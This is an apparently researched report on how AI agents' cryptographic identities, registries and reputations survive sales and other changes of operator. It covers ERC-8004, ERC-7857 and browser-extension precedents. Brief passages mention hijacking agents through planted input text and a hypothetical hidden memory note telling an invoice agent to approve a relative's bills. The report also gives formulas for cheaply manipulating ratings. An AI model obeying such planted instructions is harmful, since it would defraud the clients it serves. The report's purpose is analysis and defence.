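# Identity and accountability for autonomous AI agents that pass between operators

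## What a cryptographic identity proves, and how agents change hands

An AI agent is software, built on an AI model, that acts through tools or accounts without a person approving each step. Agents order goods, send email, edit company records and give work to other agents. An agent normally has an operator, the person or organisation that runs it and can change its instructions, software or keys. It may also have a separate owner, who holds legal or technical title to it, and a principal, on whose behalf it acts. One firm can fill all three roles, or different parties can fill them. For example, a vendor may run an agent for a shop under licence from the company that owns it.

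Anyone who deals with an agent more than once needs a way to recognise it. Usually the agent presents a credential, which is a key, token or signed statement used to prove its identity or permissions. But credentials are data, so they can pass from one party to another. An operator can sell an agent along with its keys, lend out the account it runs in, or have the keys stolen. Afterwards, the agent's signatures still verify and its permissions still work, even though a different party may now be the one who should be accountable for it.

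### Keys and signatures

Most identity schemes for agents rest on digital signatures, for which NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023) sets the rules in US federal agencies (NIST is the National Institute of Standards and Technology). The signer generates a key pair: a private key, which stays secret, and a public key, which anyone may have. To sign a message m, the signer's software usually runs it through a hash function H, which condenses it to a short digest, and then combines the digest with the private key. The receiver repeats the hash and runs a check with the public key:

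```
signature = Sign(private key, H(m))
Verify(public key, H(m), signature) = valid or invalid
```

Changing a single character of the message makes the signature check fail, and in practice nobody without the private key can produce a signature that passes. The operator's name is not an input to the check, so it cannot affect the result.

A public key is a long number that doesn't identify its owner, so somebody has to record whose it is in a registry, a certificate or a contract. The party named in that record is the operator on record. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026) describes how a national identity layer in China links keys to people. Each person verifies their identity once, then registers a public key for each new agent and accepts a credential that ties the key to the verified identity. The link is good evidence of who registered the key, but if that person later gives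 the private key to someone else without telling anyone, the record will still name the person who registered it.

Under NIST's signature standard, a recipient can show a signature to a third party as evidence of who signed, because the signatory cannot easily disown it later. The standard says this depends on signatories keeping their private keys secret. A sale that includes the key breaks that condition, so orders that the buyer signs afterwards look like evidence against the seller.

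Guidance on authenticating people has long had the same gap. *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Fenton and colleagues, 2025), NIST's rules for access to government systems, defines authentication as establishing that a user seeking access has control of the secrets used to authenticate. For services with return visits, it offers only "reasonable risk-based assurance" that the visitor is the same one as before. Its protections are designed against theft, not against users who deliberately share their secrets, and it says that in most cases "very few technical controls" can detect or prevent such sharing. The guidelines are about people, but a seller who passes a private key to a buyer is also deliberately sharing a secret. The highest assurance level requires a key that nobody can export from its device, which makes copying much harder but does not stop an owner from handing over the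 device or the cloud account that holds the key.

### Four separate questions

Suppose a bakery chain runs an agent that orders flour from a mill. In March the mill receives an order for two tonnes, checks the signature against the public key on file, and ships the flour. In June the chain sells the agent, including its private key, to a catering firm. The next morning the mill receives an order for nine tonnes with a valid signature. The signature shows that someone with the same private key approved exactly this order, but not whether the credit limit the mill agreed with the bakery covers the caterer, whether the caterer swapped the model overnight, or whom to invoice.

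Authentication establishes who holds the key, authorisation determines what the holder may do, attestation identifies what software is running, and accountability determines who answers for the result. The signature on the nine-tonne order is relevant only to authentication.

Many agents have no cryptographic identity of their own. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a survey of about 80 papers, standards and industry documents, cites a vendor's poll in which only 21.9% of organisations treated agents as identities in their own right, while 45.6% ran them on shared API keys. An API key is a secret string that works for anyone who has it, so the service receiving it cannot distinguish the intended agent from a thief or a colleague using the same key.

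An agent's permissions are a separate record from its identity. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, separates authentication from authorisation because they fail in different ways: an agent may present a valid token and still lack authority for the particular request. That authority usually comes by delegation, in which a principal grants the agent limited powers, and it ends when the grant expires or someone revokes it early. The identity consultant Flanagan (2026) points out in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* that a service can also confirm an agent's authority to do something without learning who granted it. This causes problems when an agent changes operators. If the mill attached the credit limit to the key, the limit went to the caterer along with the key.

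Attestation is a signed statement, usually from hardware, about which software is running. The hardware is often a trusted execution environment (TEE), a sealed part of a processor that runs code and holds keys that the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read. If the caterer leaves the bakery's software unchanged, a statement about the code is the same before and after the sale.

*How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on liability, distinguishes "thin" identity, which concerns which human is responsible for an agent's actions, from "thick" identity, which concerns tying an AI to a durable identifier that reflects a coherent set of goals. Two other papers answer the thin question differently. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) separates the mandate, which is authority to act for a principal, from ownership, which means keeping the agent running and being able to stop it. A vendor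 can therefore own an agent while a customer holds the mandate. Under this scheme, the principal is responsible while a mandate is in force, and the current owner is responsible when there is none. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) has a simpler scheme, in which ownership binds an agent to the human responsible for it and delegation gives the agent a right to act for a limited time. "Owner" therefore means the party that runs the agent and can stop it in the first scheme, but the person responsible for it in the second. Someone who has only legal title to an agent might not fit either definition.

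### How an agent changes hands

A handover is a planned and acknowledged change of operator. In an operator substitution, someone other than the operator on record runs the agent while its credentials still pass checks. The same sale can be either, depending on whether anyone updates the registry and tells the counterparties. It also matters whether the buyer rotates the key, which means replacing it with a new one while keeping the same identity.

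| Event | Key | Software | Operator | Legal owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sale of the agent | Same, unless the buyer rotates it | Same at first | Changes | Changes |
| Sale of the company that owns it | Same | Same at first | Same company, new people in control | Same company, new shareholders |
| Reassignment inside a firm | Usually the same | Same at first | Same firm, different team | Same |
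| Rental or resale of an account | Same | Same, with new instructions | Changes | Account holder on record stays the same |
| Theft of credentials | Same, now in two places | Thief may run something else | Thief acts beside or instead of the real one | Same |
| New model or instructions behind the same name | Same | Changes | Same | Same |
| Death or disappearance of the owner | Same, though perhaps nobody can reach it | Same, and may keep running | None, if the owner ran it alone | Estate or heirs after a death; same after a disappearance |

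None of these events forces a new key. Attestation would detect a swapped model, and perhaps a thief running different code, but in most of the rows where the operator changes, the software can stay the same.

The sale of a company is probably the hardest transfer to notice, because every record stays true. The company listed in the registry still owns and runs the agent, but different people decide what it does, and a counterparty would have to look beyond the company's name to find that out. Reassignment inside a firm affects outsiders less, since the same firm answers for the agent. It becomes a problem for the firm when the employee named as responsible for the agent has moved to another department and nobody else knows how to stop it.

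A site can't tell from a valid signature whether an account has been rented out. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that OpenAI's ChatGPT agent signs all its outbound web requests so that a site can distinguish them from an impersonator's. This works against impersonators, but if a subscriber rents the account to a stranger, the requests still come from ChatGPT agent and the signature is still genuine.

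After a theft, unlike a sale, the old operator is still present, so the operator and the thief can both sign as the agent. Otsuka and colleagues observe that a copied API key or model file carries no cryptographic mark to distinguish it from the original. If a sole operator dies, the agent still has working credentials, but nobody is entitled to change them.

Designers disagree about whether an agent's identity should survive new software. In *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (2026), an agent consists of its identity, memory and executable body, which continue even if the model, surrounding software and server all change, provided that an authorised party approves the successor. *SoulAuth* (2026) also lets one identity record continue across a move to a new runtime, but leaves open whether the memory, model or behaviour still amounts to "the same mind". Otsuka and colleagues instead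 describe a framework that puts a hash of the model's parameters and software version into the identity document, so that any modification invalidates the identity.

Keeping the same identity across model upgrades lets a customer with two years of records under one agent keep building on them, while tying the identity to a hash of the software lets a customer who vetted a particular model know when it has been replaced. Neither choice shows whether the operator has changed, because an identity that survives every upgrade can also survive a sale, and the hash of unmodified software is the same whoever runs it. The rule about who may approve a successor comes closer, since it at least identifies a party with that right, but if the right rests on a private key, it can be sold with everything else.

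### Identity schemes in late 2025 and 2026

*International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, November 2025) notes that if an agent causes harm, somebody has to determine which system was responsible and under whose authority it was acting. It describes three kinds of proposal. Some researchers would give agents digital identities that others can verify and audit. Others would give each instance its own identifier, so that two conversations with one model can be told apart. A third approach would let users set explicit permissions and keep logs of how the agent used them. The report concluded that this work was at an early stage and that it was too early to tell whether it would succeed at scale, with problems of cost, integration and tampering still unresolved.

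The April 2026 survey by Otsuka and colleagues is more detailed and more pessimistic. It distinguishes four things that people call an agent's identity. Model identity refers to the trained model, and agent identity to a particular configuration of instructions, tools and credentials. Workload identity belongs to one running process on one machine, and delegated identity is the authority that a human or organisation has granted. A sale can create a new workload identity without changing the model or configuration, if the buyer moves the agent to its own servers. However, a new workload identity is weak evidence of a sale on its own, because workloads start and stop all the time in ordinary use.

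They then graded ten standards, drafts and guidance documents. Only WIMSE/SPIFFE, a pair of efforts for issuing short-lived credentials to running programs after checking their properties, was graded "Available". OAuth 2.0, the standard behind "log in with" buttons, was graded "Partial" because it handles one step of delegation well but a chain of several steps badly. A2A, a protocol through which agents find and talk to one another, was also graded "Partial". Each A2A agent publishes a card that states its skills and its operator, but no third party vouches for the contents, so a new operator could leave the previous operator's name on the card.

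Of the five gaps in the survey, "agent identity integrity" is the closest to a change of operator. (The others are intent, chains of delegation, oversight, and the cost of checking everything.) Credentials can stay valid while an outsider hijacks the agent through text planted in its inputs, someone runs hundreds of copies under one identity, or one agent presents another's credential. The survey concludes that a valid credential is necessary but not sufficient. These are all attacks, though, and most of the transfers in the table above are lawful and ordinary. The executive summary says identity systems "collapsed", but the survey also reports that the payments company Block runs the SPIFFE, WIMSE and OAuth combination in production. The grades, as of early 2026, are judgments based on documents, without any testing of the systems.

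Surapani and colleagues described the standards as still "pre-convergent" at their cut-off date of 16 August 2026. OAuth 2.1 and AIMS, the proposal that covered the largest part of the problem, were both drafts, and no working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force had adopted AIMS. They found that existing tools for attributing actions, ending authority on time and keeping audit records are fairly good within one organisation. The tools fail when an agent passes between organisations, as it does in a sale, because they assume a custodian who can see the whole chain. Their list of events that should trigger revocation includes a changed prompt or model and a leaked credential, but not a change of operator.

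In November 2026, standards engineers were still working out basic concepts. Flanagan reports that a joint session of two working groups in San Francisco discussed how imprecise people had been in distinguishing the identity of a piece of software from that of one running instance.

Of these documents, the companion report to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* comes closest to addressing transfer, with a line of guidance. By its definition, credentials should be time-limited, and the agent itself should not be able to transfer them. If an agent outlives the user session that first authorised it, the report says organisations need clear policies on whether its credentials expire, transfer or require fresh authorisation, but leaves the choice to them.

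## Agents sold as blockchain tokens: ERC-8004 and ERC-7857

On some blockchains, an agent's identity is a token that its owner can sell. A blockchain is a public ledger that many computers maintain together, and a smart contract is a program that runs on it. Each account on the ledger has an address, and whoever holds the matching private key controls the account. ERC-8004, a standard for registering agents on Ethereum and compatible blockchains, represents every agent as an ERC-721 token, the usual format for non-fungible tokens (NFTs). Wallets and marketplaces that already handle digital art in this format can therefore also display and trade agents.

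The first draft of *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) did not provide for sales. It gave each agent a number, a web domain and an address but no token, and listed NFT ownership and transfer as a possible future direction. When the contracts went live on Ethereum on 29 January 2026, every registration created a token that the owner could transfer.

### The three registries

ERC-8004 defines three registries, each a smart contract with one copy per blockchain. The Identity Registry issues the token, gives the agent a number, and stores a link to a registration file that describes the agent and lists its services. The Reputation Registry holds ratings from clients. The Validation Registry is meant for independent checks of an agent's work, such as re-running a job. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li et al., 2026), the first study of ERC-8004 across several blockchains,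 found no live deployment of the Validation Registry up to 13 May 2026. Client ratings were therefore the registries' only evidence about an agent's conduct.

*ERC-8004 Identity Registry*, a guide from the blockchain infrastructure company Quicknode, distinguishes each agent's two addresses by purpose. The owner's address holds the token and is used to sell it, change the link to the registration file and appoint a wallet for the agent. The agent wallet is used to sign for the agent in daily work and, according to Xiong and colleagues, is also the agent's payout address. The owner usually keeps the key to the owner's address in secure storage, while the agent wallet's key is kept with the running software, where a thief is more likely to reach it.

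In ERC-721, an "operator" is an address that the owner allows to manage the token, for instance to update the registration file. The person who runs the agent's servers need not be an operator in this sense, and registration does not require their name. An early version of ERC-8004 on Ethereum's site includes a warning that the registry cannot guarantee that an agent's advertised capabilities work or are harmless.

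### A sale, step by step

Suppose a small firm runs an agent that checks invoices. The agent has 50 ratings averaging 95 out of 100, and the firm sells it to a stranger.

1. The firm transfers the token to the buyer's address, and the ledger publicly records the transfer.
2. In the same transaction, the registry erases the agent wallet. Until the buyer appoints a new one, the agent has no authorised signer.
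3. The buyer appoints a wallet. The registry accepts it only with a signature from that wallet's key.
4. The buyer can change the link to the registration file, and with it the agent's name, description and service addresses.
5. The agent keeps its number. It also keeps all 50 ratings, because the Reputation Registry files them under the number and not under the owner.

Erasing the wallet stops the seller from signing as the agent, and the new appointment leaves a dated entry on the ledger. A client who checks signatures against the registry will notice a change. But a signature only shows that somebody holds the key. If the sale included the old wallet's private key, the buyer can appoint the same wallet again.

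The reset also happens only when the token moves. If the firm sells the private key to its owner address, or if new shareholders buy the firm, the token doesn't move, so the registry clears nothing. Some designs have the same effect by nesting one token inside another. Under Ethereum's *ERC-8217*, an agent can belong to a "master" NFT and transfer with it. In *Add ERC 8217*, a forum thread on the proposal, developers describe a version already in use, in which the agent's token sits in an account that another NFT controls. When someone sells that NFT, the buyer gains control of the agent but the agent's own token doesn't move, so a client watching the Identity Registry for transfers would miss the sale.

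These steps give the buyer a number, a set of ratings and the right to edit a file, but no software. The buyer gets the model, instructions and memory the agent used to earn those ratings only if a private agreement with the firm includes them. According to Quicknode, no central authority can revoke a registered identity, so no administrator can step in if the buyer turns out to be a fraud.

### What the registries contained in May 2026

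Xiong and colleagues collected every registration and rating on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain (BSC) and Base from launch to 13 May 2026. They counted 173,473 registered agents.

| | Ethereum | BSC | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| No link to a registration file | 53% | 9% | 37% |
| Valid file and at least one declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
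| Ratings without evidence of an interaction | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left after removal of flagged ones | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of moving a score past 90 | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

Most of these registrations were placeholders. Based on rounded percentages, about 12,000 agents had both a valid file and a declared service, though a declared service may not work. A single template, for an "AI-driven multi-chain trading agent", supplied the description of 49,187 agents, nearly all of them on BSC. Registrations have since grown quickly. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) reports more than 550,000 agent identities on blockchain-based markets by October 2026, but that figure is weak evidence of how many are in use.

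It is unclear how many agents have been sold. Xiong and colleagues collected transfers made after registration, but they report neither a total nor the number of sales. A raw count of transfers would be misleading, because some platforms use transfers to distribute new identities to users. Xiong and colleagues found two such platforms when they traced the largest recipients. An account associated with Nookplot received 6,975 tokens at registration and passed 6,909 of them to distinct addresses, and Execution Market's account passed 125 of its 194 to 40 addresses. The platform Brickken holds an agent's token in its own account by default and moves it when the user asks for custody. Transfers like these probably make the ledger more accurate, because a user replaces a platform as the owner on record.

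The ratings are weak evidence whether or not an agent has been sold. Anyone except the agent's owner and its ERC-721 operators can submit one without showing that they hired the agent. Reviewers can attach proof of payment or a reference to a task, but almost none do, and the registry does not check what they attach. Xiong and colleagues therefore looked for reviewers' payments and found that only 6.2% of reviewers on Base had ever sent anyone, whether or not it was the agent they reviewed, the kind of digital-dollar transfer used by x402, a common payment protocol for agents.

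A Sybil is one of many identities that a single party controls while pretending to be separate people. Xiong and colleagues flagged reviewers as Sybils when the same account had first funded their wallets, directly or through a chain of other wallets. A shared funder isn't proof of a shared owner, because an exchange can be the first funder of many strangers. I expect some false positives, but the behaviour of the larger groups is hard to explain innocently. On Base, for example, one party funded 80 wallets through the same contract. Each wallet gave ten scores of 100 to ten agents, and 79 of them never did anything afterwards.

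The cost figures assume a client who trusts agents with an average rating of at least 90. The median agent rated on a 100-point scale needed only one more top rating to reach that average, so the attack cost no more than the transaction fee for one rating. The sums at risk were also small. Among agents on Base whose payments the researchers could trace, the median amount received was $0.70 and the mean was $16.74. These amounts are only a rough guide, because the researchers could not trace the many payments that go to shared wallets or through an escrow account.

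Most agents have no reputation to sell. OB-David's *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?* made a separate count on Ethereum up to 9 June 2026 and found that about 95% of agents had never received feedback from a client. Inherited ratings were therefore a problem for few agents in early 2026. The problem would grow if clients started to choose agents by score, which is the registry's purpose.

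### A good record under a new owner

Return to the invoice agent, with its 50 ratings averaging 95. Suppose the buyer replaces the software with something worthless, fails every job, and receives a score of 0 each time. If n is the number of earlier ratings, m their average and k the number of failures since the sale, the agent's score is:

```
score = (n × m) / (n + k)
```

If an agent has 50 ratings averaging 95 and each failure is rated 0, two failures lower its score to 4,750 / 52, or 91.3. A third lowers it to 89.6, below a client's threshold of 90. An agent with 500 earlier ratings at the same average would need 28 failures to fall below 90, so a bad buyer can keep using an agent with a longer good history for more time before it falls below the threshold.

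| Failures since the sale | Score with 50 earlier ratings | Score with 500 earlier ratings | Score counted per owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.0 | 95.0 | None yet |
| 1 | 93.1 | 94.8 | 0 |
| 3 | 89.6 | 94.4 | 0 |
| 10 | 79.2 | 93.1 | 0 |
| 28 | 60.9 | 89.96 | 0 |

The figures in the table apply if every disappointed client leaves a rating. If only one in four does, the buyer can disappoint about 12 clients before the smaller record drops below 90, and about 112 before the larger one does.

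If each owner has a separate score, one rated failure exposes the buyer, and even before that clients can see that the new owner has no record. But an honest buyer who keeps the same staff and software also starts from nothing. Showing the agent's full record alongside the current owner's would avoid most of this loss. A client who sees "95 over 50 jobs, none since the transfer on 3 June" can decide how much weight to give the old record. The registry's averaging function filters ratings by reviewer and topic, not by owner. However, the ledger records ratings and transfers in order, so an outside scoring service could split the record at each transfer.

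Splitting the record would not help against a sale that leaves the token in place, or against a buyer who manufactures ratings. Once the score is down to 90, nine ratings of 100 cancel out each failure. At the median fee on Base that costs about 2.4 cents. The buyer may not need nine, because the registry accepts numbers far outside the range from 0 to 100. Xiong and colleagues derive the single value that moves an average from m to any target t:

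```
required value = (n + 1) × t − n × m
```

In the example, the agent has 53 ratings after its third failure, and they add up to 4,750. A single rating of 380 (54 × 95 − 4,750) would restore the average to 95. The most-rated agent in the study had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would have reduced that average to 0.

These attacks work on a plain average over all reviewers, which the standard discourages. A client is supposed to choose which reviewers to count, and one who counts only firms it knows would ignore the buyer's invented customers. But that client would still count genuine ratings from before the sale, so filtering reviewers and splitting the record by owner solve different problems. Xiong and colleagues recommend using a median or trimmed average, limiting each reviewer's influence and tying ratings to verifiable payments, but none of these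 measures deals with a change of owner.

Zhang and colleagues would limit the loss instead of repairing the score. In AgentValve, a payment goes through only if a path of trust with enough spare capacity connects the client to the provider. Each payment reserves some of that capacity, and negative feedback uses it up permanently. Creating thousands of fake identities (Sybils) doesn't raise the limit, because the capacity has to come from honest participants. The design addresses Sybils rather than the sale of agents, so a buyer would presumably inherit whatever trust the old owner had built up, but could cheat clients only up to that amount.

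A client can do something similar without any new protocol. It can watch the ledger for transfers of the agents it hires, cut an agent's spending limit when it is transferred, and restore the limit after the new owner has completed some work. This takes little effort and catches ordinary token sales. To learn of other changes of control, the client needs a contract that requires the owner to give notice beforehand.

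### Should an agent's identity be transferable?

The main argument for transferable identity is that agents sometimes change hands for legitimate reasons. Quicknode gives the examples of a team that hands off an agent and a company that acquires an agent along with its history. The software and the people may all stay, in which case the old ratings remain a fair guide. Clients also don't need to find the agent again under a new number. Quicknode says this is why the designers ruled out "soulbound" tokens, which nobody can move from the address that first received them.

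RNWY, which sells soulbound identities for agents, makes the opposite case in *Why ERC-8004 Needs a Soulbound Layer* (2026). In its example, an agent manages investments for eight months and builds a clean record. The operator then sells the token, and the buyer uses the record to commit fraud before the ratings reflect it. RNWY would keep ERC-8004 for finding agents and add a soulbound token that proves the identity has not been transferred. Riskier services could require both, while less risky ones could accept ERC-8004 alone.

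*Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)*, another proposal, goes further and blocks every transfer, so nobody can sell a reputation to "a successor that did not earn it". The agent stays tied to one account permanently, which makes recovery from theft harder unless the account allows the operator to replace its keys.

RNWY's scenario is realistic, but RNWY overstates how hidden a token sale is when it says users have "no indication that control changed hands". The transfer is public, and the registry clears the agent wallet. RNWY's main real-life example doesn't involve a sale. According to RNWY, an insider at a project called BasisOS posed as an AI agent for nearly a month in 2025 and stole $531,000. A soulbound token would have stayed with the insider throughout.

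The disagreement depends on whether people would sell the private key if they could not sell the token. RNWY thinks they would not, because the same key controls the seller's other assets. That is true of a wallet with many uses, but a seller who plans ahead can give each agent its own wallet and sell only that wallet's key. The ledger would then show the original owner indefinitely. A ban on transfers may therefore stop some sales and hide others, and a hidden sale is worse for a client than a public one. RNWY acknowledges that soulbound tokens do not stop a bad operator from starting again under a new identity.

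On balance, I think transferable tokens whose record shows a visible break at each sale are the better default, because they give an honest seller no reason to hide the sale. Soulbound tokens make more sense where the rating is about a particular person's judgement and a client can check by other means that this person is still involved.

In both systems, an owner's address is a poor substitute for the name of a responsible party. ERC-8226, a proposal its developers describe in the ERC-8004 discussion thread, would attach a mandate to the agent's number. The mandate identifies a verified principal and limits what the agent may do, for how long and with how much money. Other contracts would look up the principal in the mandate instead of inferring it from the signing key. This works well when a company moves its agent to a new custodian, because the principal stays the same. After a sale,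 the mandate could be misleading, because it might still name the old principal until it expires or someone revokes it.

### Advance notice of changes

A buyer who wants to exploit an agent's past record will often change what the agent does. Under ERC-8004, the owner can immediately replace the link to the agent's registration file. The registry publishes an event for each change, and earlier links stay on the ledger, but clients learn of a change only after it takes effect.

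*ERC-8172* (Cyberpaisa) proposes an optional waiting period. When the owner submits a new link, the contract announces it, and the change takes effect after a delay during which the owner can cancel. Clients and monitoring services can use the delay to inspect the new file or stop sending work. *The Shape-Shifting Agent* (Antoine, 2026), a blog post for a company that sells blockchain monitoring, points out that the proposal sets no minimum delay, so a registry could set it to zero. The proposal was still waiting for a reviewer in March 2026.

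The waiting period applies only to changes to the link. If the link leads to an ordinary web page, the owner can edit the page without changing the link. A client can prevent this by requiring storage where the address is a hash of the file, so that any edit produces a new address. But even an unchanged file may list a service address where the owner has replaced the model. ERC-8172 also does not delay transfers of the token, so a buyer who keeps the old file and replaces the software behind it would trigger no announcement.

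Merlini Ferrão (2026), in *On-Chain Input Trust Boundaries for ERC-8004 Agents*, proposes that an agent's system log a hash of its declared settings, including the model and its provider, after each significant action. A client could compare this hash with the one from registration and notice a change. However, the operator writes the log, and Merlini Ferrão accepts that an agent can log the correct hashes while taking other actions that it does not log. A buyer who replaced the model could keep reporting the old one, so the log is a useful record of what changed only if the buyer is honest.

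### ERC-7857: selling the agent's contents

*ERC-7857* (Wu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) addresses delivery of the agent itself, which ERC-8004 leaves to the buyer and seller. It argues that an agent consists of its model, memory and character definition, and that these are usually what the buyer is paying for. With an ordinary NFT, anyone can copy these data if they are public, and if the seller has encrypted them, the buyer may receive the token but be unable to read them.

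Under ERC-7857, the data stay in encrypted storage outside the blockchain. The token holds a hash of each encrypted file. During a sale, a program called the prover decrypts the data with the old key and encrypts them again with a new one. It then encrypts the new key so that only the holder of the buyer's private key can open it:

```
before the sale:  C_old = Encrypt(K_old, data)     h_old = H(C_old)
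after the sale:   C_new = Encrypt(K_new, data)     h_new = H(C_new)
for the buyer:    sealed key = Encrypt(buyer's public key, K_new)
```

Here K is an encryption key, C an encrypted file and h its hash. The buyer, or an assistant the buyer has appointed, confirms that the new file is available by signing a statement that includes both hashes. A smart contract checks the proof and compares h_old with the hash on the token. It then replaces the token's hash with h_new, changes the owner and publishes the sealed key. The buyer can then open the sealed key and read the data.

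The transfer proof therefore covers five points:

- The prover had the file that matches the old hash.
- The prover decrypted it and encrypted the same contents again.
- The new hash matches the new file.
- The new key is sealed for the buyer and nobody else.
- The buyer or the assistant has confirmed that the new file is in storage.

This establishes much more than an ordinary NFT sale does. A seller cannot take the money and deliver an empty file instead of the one the token refers to, and a buyer who has signed for the file cannot easily claim that it never arrived.

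#### Hardware and zero-knowledge versions

The standard allows two kinds of proof. In the hardware-based kind, the prover runs inside a trusted execution environment, which can handle secrets from both parties and re-encrypt the data without showing the new key to the seller. The contract relies on a signature from the hardware, so the buyer has to trust the chip and whoever configured the check.

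The other version uses a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. It avoids special hardware, but it cannot combine private keys from several parties, so the seller has to act as the prover and knows the new key. Wu and colleagues warn that the buyer must re-encrypt the data at the next update, or the seller can read the update too. If an agent learns from its clients' invoices, a single update without re-encryption could give the seller a copy of everything it has learned since the sale.

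The example code published with the standard supports only the hardware version. The zero-knowledge check is marked "TODO" and rejects every proof. An administrator can replace the contract that verifies proofs, so a buyer who relies on this code must also trust the administrator. Developers can write something better, but a buyer should check the contract behind a particular token before assuming that it gives the protection the standard describes.

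Besides the transfer with a proof, the code has a plain transfer function that changes the owner without re-encrypting the data. The ledger then shows a new owner, but the data are still encrypted with the seller's key.

#### Clones and usage rights

An owner can also clone an agent. The contract creates a second token for another party, with the same data encrypted under a new key, and the original owner keeps the first token. Cloning is useful to a developer who sells many copies of one agent, but it is a problem for a buyer who thinks they are getting the only copy. The contract publicly logs each clone, so the buyer can check for clones before paying. Comparing the hashes of the encrypted files would not reveal a clone, because the hashes differ even though the contents are the same.

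With usage rights, an owner can let someone use the agent without letting them read its data. A component called the sealed executor checks the user's signature against a list on the token, runs the request in private and returns the answer. The arrangement depends on the sealed executor, but Wu and colleagues leave its design outside the standard. The executor might be trusted hardware, encryption that allows computing on encrypted data, or a company that both sides trust.

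In the example code, a sale does not clear the list of authorised users. If the invoice firm had given access to three customers and a former contractor, all four could still use the agent after the buyer took over, as long as the sealed executor followed the list. The buyer can read the list and remove each person, but has to know to do this. ERC-8004 automatically clears the agent wallet when an agent is sold, which is safer.

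### What the transfer proof leaves open

The proof does not show that the seller has deleted anything. The old key still opens the old encrypted file, and the seller may also have a readable copy. After the sale, the seller could run the same agent under another name or sell it again. If the agent had only run in sealed hardware, and the keys had never left it, the seller might have no copy to keep. But ERC-7857 doesn't require that, and a prover needs access to the original data anyway. I don't see how any proof about the buyer's new file could rule out an old copy elsewhere. The practical remedy is a contract in which the seller promises to delete its copies and not to run the agent, with a payment due if a copy turns up.

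The proof also doesn't show that the buyer is getting the agent that earned the reputation. In the example code, the owner can replace the token's data at any time without a proof. A seller could swap a good model for a poor one the day before the sale, and a valid transfer would deliver the poor one. The ledger records the replacement, so a careful buyer would ask about any recent change and test the exact version that the hash identifies.

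An agent may have both an ERC-8004 token for its identity and an ERC-7857 token for its contents, and neither standard requires the two to move together. The invoice firm could sell the number and ratings to one buyer and the model and memory to another, and both sales would be valid. A client who looked up the ratings would find the first buyer, who has none of the software that produced them. To avoid this, a sale contract can list both tokens and make payment conditional on receiving them together.

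The memory is perhaps the riskiest part of the purchase. Re-encryption preserves it exactly, including anything harmful. Suppose the invoice agent's memory contains a note to approve all bills from a supplier owned by the seller's cousin. The proof would confirm only that the note had arrived intact. The memory could also hold passwords or confidential details that the seller's clients never agreed to share with the buyer.

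*ERC-8350*, a proposal for recording the history of an agent's memory, would help with part of this. It numbers each update and links it to the previous state, so that an outsider can detect a missing update, a return to an earlier state or two contradictory histories under one identity. A buyer could then see whether the seller had rolled back the memory before the sale. But the history would still be valid if a harmful note entered through a normal, authorised update.

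For now, the buyer has to inspect the memory, and hidden instructions are easy to miss among thousands of stored notes. It is safer to run the agent first on test invoices, without access to real accounts, and compare its decisions with those of a copy with an empty memory. If the two disagree about a supplier, the buyer can start with the notes about that supplier. A buyer who cannot run this test can discard the memory and keep the model, but loses some of what they paid for.

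## Browser extensions that turned harmful after a sale

A browser extension is a small program that adds a feature to a web browser, such as blocking adverts or taking screenshots. Many can read and change the pages a user opens. Developers have been selling extensions for years, and some buyers have used the next update to send malware to everyone who already had the extension. These sales are a useful precedent for agents that change hands, because an extension keeps its listing, permissions and valid signature after a sale, much as a tokenised agent keeps its number and ratings.

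### How an extension changes hands

A developer requests the transfer of an extension in Google's Chrome Web Store through the *Chrome Web Store One Stop Support* form. The extension keeps its ID. Another developer told Aleksei (2022), in *Question about owner change of the extension*, that the extension would also keep its reviews and ratings, and that existing users would still get updates. A member of the Chrome team told CB (2024), in *Transferring Items to new Developer Account Questions*, that a transfer did not affect the "Featured" badge, which Google gave to extensions it considered high quality.

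Chrome normally installs updates without asking the user, and it accepts the new owner's update because nothing it checks has changed. According to Google's *Verified uploads in the Chrome Web Store* (2025), the store signs each package automatically with a key that Google manages. Anyone with access to the developer's dashboard can therefore publish an update with a valid signature. The signature shows that the package came through the store, but not who wrote it. Since May 2025, developers have been able to require a second signature from a key of their own. This stops someone who breaks into the account without obtaining the key, but a seller can give the key to the buyer.

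The buyer may not need a transfer. Google's *Share ownership* explains that a developer can add members to the publisher account that owns an extension, and an administrator can manage the other members. The seller could presumably make the buyer an administrator and then leave, and the extension would stay with the same publisher. In a reply to Morgaut's *I would like to transfert the ownership of a google extension* (2019), another developer recommended a Google account that all the owners could share.

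Under Google's *Permission warning guidelines*, if an update adds a permission that triggers a warning, Chrome disables the extension until the user accepts the new permission. A change of owner does not trigger this, and a buyer whose extension can already read every page may not need any more permissions.

Microsoft asks both the old and the new publisher of an Edge extension to confirm a transfer, and the process takes about three weeks. For Firefox, Mozilla's *Add-on ownership* tells owners to add the new owner's email address to the listing and remove their own, without contacting Mozilla. Microsoft's procedure gives better evidence that both sides agreed to the transfer. However, the Edge listing shows the old owner's name until the new owner publishes an update, so a user who checks it just before a harmful first update would still see the name of the developer they trusted.

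### The Great Suspender, 2020–2021

The Great Suspender, a free Chrome extension with about two million users, saved memory by pausing inactive tabs. *Malware in open-source web extensions* (McConnell, 2021) describes how the extension's creator, Dean Oemcke, transferred the store listing and the public code repository to a new maintainer in June 2020. Oemcke announced the change on GitHub, the site that hosted the code. The announcement, which most users had no reason to read, mentioned a purchase but did not identify the buyer.

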